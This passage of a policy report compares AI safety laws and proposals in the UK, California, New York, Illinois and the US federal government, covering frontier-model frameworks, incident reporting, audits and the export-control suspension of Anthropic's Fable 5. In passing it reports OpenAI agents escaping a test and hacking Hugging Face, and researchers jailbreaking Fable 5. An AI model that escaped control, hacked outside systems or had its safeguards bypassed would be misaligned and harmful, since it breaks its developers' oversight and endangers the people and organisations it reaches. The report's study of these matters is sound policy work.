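The United Kingdom has relied mainly on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities and tries to defeat their safeguards, but developers give it access by agreement, and it has no power to block a release. The Online Safety Act 2023 legally requires services within its scope to deal with illegal content, including terrorist content. It was written for social media and search engines, so it covers only some chatbots, depending on how they work. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the illegal-content duties to all AI chatbots. These duties could apply when a chatbot produces terrorist propaganda or instructions, which Article 55 may not cover, but they would not require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

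## American state laws and the limits on what states may require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind frontier developers. All three require large developers to write down their protections against catastrophic misuse and follow them, but none sets a minimum standard for those protections. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that went further, but the governor vetoed it.

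### SB 1047 and the duty of reasonable care

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would also have covered versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to alter. Its duties would have applied to companies that did business in California, wherever they were based.

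The developer would have had to take reasonable care that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or crimes the model committed on its own, as well as other harms of similar gravity. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks and submit a statement of compliance, and from 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have had to know who their customers were, a duty similar to the banking rules on customer checks.

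Reasonable care, a familiar standard in negligence law, is a duty concerning how developers act, not the outcome. An early draft of the bill required "reasonable assurance", which Wiener softened to reasonable care. Critics said that even the softer version would force developers to be confident that nobody could use a model to cause a catastrophe. Supporters replied that reasonable care does not require certainty, and that developers already owed it under existing law. If so, the bill mainly added written plans, audits and a public official to enforce them.

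The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He also warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security.

The first objection makes more sense for hiring software than for misuse. A public chatbot's setting changes from low-risk to high-risk when a terrorist opens an account, and the developer can't know in advance when that will happen. The second objection is stronger, and also applies to the EU's threshold. But it is an argument for covering more models, and supporters pointed out that the state could adjust the threshold. A year later, Newsom signed a narrower law with the same 10²⁶ figure.

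### What SB 53 requires

That law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also by Wiener. It has been in force since 1 January 2026. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law and that it had lost provisions on safety and liability.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These companies have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased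 models from theft. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with every new frontier model. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

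- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition covers a terrorist who gets expert help with a nerve agent, but it leaves out much of the misuse that has happened. A lorry bomb that kills 60 people doesn't qualify, because conventional explosives are not on the list. Neither does an attack in which a hacker directs an AI agent step by step, because a human is overseeing it. The case of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate whose agents did nearly all the work is harder to classify, but the damage would still have to exceed $1 billion to qualify.

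The statute also excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is a crude legal test for uplift, the help a model gives beyond what other sources provide.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For a company with annual sales of $40 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be more than a thousand times larger.

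### What happens when a company keeps a weak promise

Suppose Company A promises in its framework to run a single test for biological weapons. Before each release, staff will ask the model 200 plainly worded questions, and the company will release the model if it refuses at least 80% of them. The framework doesn't cover jailbreaks. The next model refuses 168 questions, or 84%, so the company publishes the score and releases the model.

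A user who asks one of these questions has about a one in six chance of getting an answer on the first try, and probably a better chance after rewording it. Yet Company A wrote and published a framework, followed it, and reported the result honestly. Because SB 53 sets no minimum score, the attorney general would struggle to find a violation.

Company B makes a much stricter promise not to release a model unless its safeguards withstand 100 hours of attack by experts. The safeguards on its next model last 90 hours, and the company releases it anyway. Company B has broken its own framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, although its safeguards are far better than Company A's. It could have avoided this by first lowering the promise to 80 hours, because the law lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

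A few provisions put some pressure on Company A. It can't describe its safeguards as robust, because that would be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Its framework must also describe how it incorporates recognised standards and industry best practice. The attorney general might argue that a framework which ignores them is not a "compliant document", but a court could just as easily read that clause as requiring only a description. Publicity is probably the more reliable pressure, since customers, journalists and rivals can all see the 80% figure.

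John Bailey defends this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Fixed numbers do become outdated quickly, but his argument works best for companies that already want good safeguards and might be tempted to drop them quietly, and mandatory transparency does little about a company that never promised any.

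SB 53 holds AI companies to the frameworks they write themselves, so vague wording in a framework helps the company. The first well-known accusation under the law involved such wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

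The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different weakness in SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not apply to the break-in, and that Wiener thought it had been a mistake to settle for the narrower law. SB 53 did not apply because of how it defines a critical safety incident. Two of the definition's four categories require death or bodily injury, and OpenAI's agents hurt nobody. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the episode demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

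Legislators chose this limit. A California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment to SB 53 that narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. If someone tried to make a nerve agent and police arrested him before he hurt anyone, the developer would probably have nothing to report, as under the EU Act's wording.

Some of these limits may change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois have already copied much of the law's text.

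### New York's first draft and its final law

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that was closer to SB 1047. That text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required "appropriate safeguards" and barred a large developer from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, through a CBRN weapon or serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could have sought a court order as well as penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

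The text also covered harm inflicted by a human attacker. Such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and a different design, better security or better safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

If a man killed 150 people with a nerve agent after a chatbot corrected his mistakes, the chat history might prove the first condition, and evidence that competitors' filters blocked the same questions would help prove the last. The middle condition would be difficult to prove because, although an attack by one user among hundreds of millions is possible, a developer would deny that it was probable. Company A would still have been at legal risk under this text, because the attorney general could have called its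 80% refusal rate an inappropriate safeguard before anybody was hurt.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her complaint that the draft imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Engineers do have to guess what phrases like "appropriate safeguards" require, as they do in Europe, but the rewrite dropped the duty instead of making it more specific.

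Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the first version and adopts California's definitions, including the threshold of 50 people and the narrow list of incidents. It drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the rule that required reporting a critical failure of a technical control if the failure gave evidence of an increased risk. That reporting rule might have covered the nerve-agent case that ends in an early arrest.

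New York kept some provisions stricter than California's. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, and must report a critical incident within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The department also supervises New York's banks, so it has experience checking whether a company's compliance programme works in practice. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the new office and pay its share of the costs.

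Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original act, has tried to restore some of what it lost. In May 2026 he introduced a bill in the New York State Senate (2026) to set minimum standards for safety frameworks, which would address Company A directly. Another Gounardes bill in the New York State Senate provides for outside verifiers to check whether a developer complies with its own framework, which would catch Company B but not Company A.

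### Illinois and the auditors

Illinois has already made outside checks compulsory through SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Pritzker thinks Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but have been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

Illinois was the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate sent on for final passage, gives auditors access to unredacted documents, bars any financial interest between auditor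 and developer, and forbids payment that depends on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

| Law | Main duty | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework | 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, first text | Appropriate safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced before taking effect |
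| New York RAISE Act, amended | Publish and follow a detailed framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a framework; yearly audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

An auditor can find problems that a regulator would miss if it saw only the published documents, such as monitoring software that staff switched off months ago. Prosecutors used that kind of internal evidence against TD Bank. But the Illinois auditor checks whether the company complies with the act, whose safeguard requirements mostly refer back to the company's own framework. The auditor may recommend improvements where a company has departed from the requirements, but Company A has met them and would pass its audit.

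California legislators introduced two bills in 2025 concerning those who audit or certify AI systems. As first drafted, SB 813 let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification was voluntary and gave developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 called for a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. These drafts could have made audits more trustworthy, but neither required frontier developers to meet a particular standard of protection against misuse.

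### Whether an order to refuse limits speech

A state might set a real minimum by ordering developers to make their models refuse certain requests, such as requests for nerve-agent recipes. Opponents would invoke the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. A law that restricts speech about a particular subject is content-based, and courts usually strike down such laws unless they serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

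The First Amendment objection rests on the rights of developers and users, and does not depend on a chatbot having rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. A developer arguably makes similar choices when it trains a model to answer in a certain way. Users also have a right to receive information, and a toxicologist, for example, may have a good reason to ask about nerve agents.

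One reply is that a model's output isn't speech. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that stage that its chatbots' output was protected speech. That ruling does not bind other courts. A general rule that model output isn't speech would also be uncomfortable, since it would let a state forbid chatbots to criticise its governor.

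The better reply is that even if the output is speech, its protection has limits. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. But both cases depended on the speaker's state of mind. The publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals, and the ban applied to people who knowingly helped a terrorist group. A chatbot's developer normally doesn't intend to help criminals or terrorists and doesn't know who is asking.

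A narrow order to refuse help with CBRN weapons would still have a reasonable chance in court. Preventing mass death is among the strongest interests a government can have, and the state could exempt verified scientists to reduce the burden on lawful research. An order to refuse anything useful to terrorists would probably fail, because it would also restrict the work of historians, reporters and novelists.

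The three state laws avoid most of this dispute because they do not order refusals, but they do force companies to publish statements, which raises a separate objection about compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. A developer could argue that requiring a safety framework is similar. The state would answer that courts allow it to require factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own product, and that the results of a pathogen test are closer to a chemical safety sheet than to a view on hate speech. This answer is good for test results but weaker for the parts of a framework where a company must explain what level of risk it considers too high.

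### Whether Washington can displace state rules

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the order targeted any law the agencies judged to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous AI laws. In January 2026 the Department of Justice announced a task force to challenge the laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the administration.

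An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president's instructions to agencies are not a statute, and an agency can override state rules only with authority from Congress. The government's lawyers therefore have to persuade judges that the Constitution or existing federal legislation forbids the state laws.

Their broadest argument relies on the limits on states that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. New York's act applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, and a developer that runs one model nationwide may end up following the strictest state's rules everywhere. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to make in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most of the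 affected farms were in other states. The AI laws also treat local and outside companies alike. Their definitions largely match, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all three ordinary deadlines.

A narrower argument relies on consumer law. The executive order directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. This argument seems unlikely to defeat a law on safeguards against misuse, because a model that declines to explain how to culture anthrax has not deceived anyone, and none of the three laws dictates a model's outputs.

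Congress has much more power than the president to displace state laws on frontier AI, because it can do so by statute. Several federal proposals would do this to varying degrees. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, allows for this. The act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. But the Constitution does not require Congress to replace the state laws it displaces. If Congress displaced them without setting duties of its own, American developers' safety frameworks would largely be voluntary again.

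## The American federal accord and the bills in Congress

No U.S. federal statute requires a developer to test a model for misuse before releasing it. The government has relied on promises from the largest companies, though in June 2026 it also used an export law to force one of them to take a model offline. Members of Congress have since proposed replacing the promises with legal duties. Their bills differ most in what happens after a bad test result. Some would keep the model off the market until an official approves it, while others would let the company sell it until an official intervenes.

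### Voluntary tests and the June executive order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal body that tests frontier models. In August 2024, under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let its researchers examine new models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary, so a company could stop cooperating without breaking the law, and CAISI cannot block a release based on what it finds.

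President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary federal agency reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The news site TensorFeed reported that a review can last up to 30 days before release and focuses on cybersecurity and national security. It also reported that the White House had pulled an earlier version on 28 May, hours before the planned signing, after calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. That version allowed 90 days for review and treated participation as expected.

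### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

On 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside organisations, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend). They also promised to give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems, to accept outside evaluation, and to have an independent board committee review progress.

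Most of these promises concern models that act on their own, so a company could keep them all and still do little to stop a terrorist from using its chatbot. Asked about such people, Trump said "we are going to nab them" and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. That means catching criminals after they have used a model.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published a set, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

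| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly which technical safety controls it plans, and when they will come |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance |

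A company that misses one of these dates faces no penalty under the accord, and the government gains no new power over its models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The accord also sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the report two years later and still comply.

The federal ban on deceptive practices might apply in an extreme case, such as a company that claimed to have an auditor when it had none. Hiring one a month late would be much harder to call deception. The more likely consequences are bad publicity and the displeasure of an administration that has other powers. That displeasure had already hurt Anthropic in June.

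### How the government took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small group of partners that use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter saying it would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check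 its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no additional help. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models it used, so others could check the result.

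#### The legal power

Lutnick used export law. The letter cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

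Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to American companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal site Just Security.

Using one on Fable 5 stretched the law in several ways. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its code or its file of trained parameters, as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad types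 a prompt and receives a reply. The rules on military intelligence also name particular countries, whereas the order covered every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency process in the 2018 act, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, gave a partial answer in July, when he told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

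#### What the government got

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic said that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. It also promised government evaluators early access to future models and their safeguards, help from its engineers, a large amount of computing power, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

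No federal AI statute could have required any of this. On 26 June another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first. In practice, the voluntary system had started to work somewhat like licensing, but without published criteria or a deadline for an answer.

The missing criteria matter because the government appeared to demand that a model have no jailbreaks, even narrow ones. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that recalling a model whenever somebody found a narrow jailbreak would halt essentially all new releases by every frontier developer. Testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant. Anthropic had just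 lost its best product, so it had an interest in calling the standard impossible. Still, a rule against any jailbreak would be close to a duty of result, and no law in force in Europe, China or the American states sets one for safeguards.

Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill, announced in Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.

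### Six proposals for a federal law

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the main proposals, in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in committee. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases. Much of this resembles California's SB 53. The important addition is that the under secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks and rules for licensing the auditors, according to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). Company A, with its 200 plainly worded questions, might fail a federal minimum that required testing against jailbreaks.

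Trahan has since revised the bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the new version with the two other bills they consider serious, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

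In September a group of senators was discussing a duty of care similar to the one in California's vetoed SB 1047. Under the version described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) had said that senators might introduce a bill by mid-September. Hashim and colleagues do not list such a bill among the three serious ones on the table in December.

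Organisations outside Congress have also written proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys a dangerous system and would ban the most dangerous systems. Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft among lawmakers until Politico obtained it in October.

| Proposal | Who tests | Standard | Who can block a release | How soon |
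|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard | New regulator in Commerce | July version allowed 180 days to write the main rules |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval | New regulator in Commerce, by withholding approval | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards set by the government | Commerce secretary | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
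| Senate talks | Developer would supply proof on request | Reasonable steps to prevent harm | Federal government | Under negotiation |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Independent testers | Testing for all covered systems, a ban for the worst | The ban would apply by law | Before use or deployment |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | Foreseeable, imminent risk from a short list of causes | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to | When the court rules |

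All six target the companies with the most capable models, though they differ on which companies qualify. The July version of FRONTIER sorts developers into three tiers. Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the bill's link to spending on AI research as a way to spare smaller firms.

Anthropic's draft has the most demanding test for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within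 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

According to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the department would next have to ask a federal court for an order and present its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

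### A model that fails an outside test on explosives

Suppose a developer tests a new model with questions about explosives, finds that it refuses to answer them, and prepares to release it. An outside tester with more time and skill then gets the model to fix flaws in a design for a large vehicle bomb. The tester reports the result, and no one has built a bomb.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the tester would work for a verification organisation. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, the July text, defines catastrophic risk by the familiar thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. It names dangers including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As under SB 53, a vehicle bomb is none of these. If the revised bill keeps that definition, the regulator would struggle to justify blocking the model. The revised bill sets no binding safety standard that the model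 could fail. The developer would be in trouble mainly if its own framework had promised to stop the model from helping with explosives. Otherwise the model would probably go on sale.

The MONITOR Act is likely to produce a different result, because the developer needs approval before it can release anything. An official would have the failed test result and would not have to prove that a disaster was coming. If the approval criteria did not mention explosives, the developer could argue that the official had no right to refuse. But the model would stay off the market during the dispute, and the developer could end the dispute fastest by fixing the safeguard.

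Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the company could find the problem before the developer's own staff used the model. If the government's safety standards covered explosives, the model would have to meet them, and the commerce secretary could block it if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. But if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until July 2028. Until then the secretary would have only emergency orders, which the sponsors intend for a "serious and immediate danger". A chatbot that can help someone make a bomb probably doesn't qualify if no one is known to be planning an attack.

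Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could release the model the same day. Explosives are not on the list of causes, so the evaluator would have no duty to warn the Commerce Department, and the department would have no grounds to go to court. The draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

If the outside test had instead shown that the model gave expert help with a biological weapon, all four proposals would offer some way to block the model, but Anthropic's draft requires the risk to be imminent. A lawyer for the developer could argue that a model on a server poses no imminent risk until a capable person decides to misuse it. By then it may be too late to go to court.

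Congress could include explosives by adopting the definition in the federal crime of using a weapon of mass destruction, which covers ordinary bombs. A jury convicted the surviving Boston Marathon bomber of that crime in 2015. Regulators would then have to distinguish real uplift from chemistry that anyone can find in a library, and allow for legitimate use by mining and demolition engineers. That is difficult, but the topics Boko Haram's fighters asked chatbots about included explosives and did not include nerve agents.

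### Private auditors or government testers

The sharpest criticism of Anthropic's draft concerns its evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Like the Illinois law, the draft forbids payment that depends on the results, but an evaluator who finds too many problems can still expect to lose the client the next year.

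After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the language on state laws, which he called "not precise enough", and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

Licensing auditors, as FRONTIER would, makes it harder for cheap, undemanding ones to set up business, but it takes time. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that the private market in the July bill would take years to develop, while the bill would have overridden state laws immediately.

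The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem by having the government do the testing, which could be faster. In a critique of a separate plan by OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that government testers could cover the frontier labs, since there are only about five, and could be more independent than private testers. It also gives the main reason for caution, which is that OpenAI's plan would let a developer go ahead if CAISI had not finished testing by a deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staff and equipment. The EU's AI Office already has this difficulty.

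Senator Schiff favours independent monitors inside AI companies. Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that a law is needed to require them at every company. The same argument applies to the Joint Commitment, which binds only its signatories and has no penalty for those that break it.

### Speed and discretion

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills and its 18-month delay its biggest problem. Writing standards and hiring people who can test frontier models take time, and the sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) stresses that the bill can adapt as the technology changes and that it includes emergency powers. Those powers address the problem of delay for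 a model that could start an epidemic next week, but not for one that makes a few hundred criminals somewhat more dangerous over the following year. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with simple duties, such as incident reports and access for government testers.

Critics of Anthropic's draft have a similar worry about the courts. The burden of proof may be a bigger problem than delay, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within days when a danger is urgent. A judge with no technical staff would have to independently assess a biological or cyber risk and consider the harm that an order would do. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, notes that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. Calvin thinks the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

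Still, the Fable 5 episode gives some support to Anthropic's side. One official withdrew a model worldwide with a letter that gave no reasons, over an ability that weaker models apparently shared. A company that has been through that has good reason to want a judge involved. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the draft less kindly. He thinks it shows a company that is more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone.

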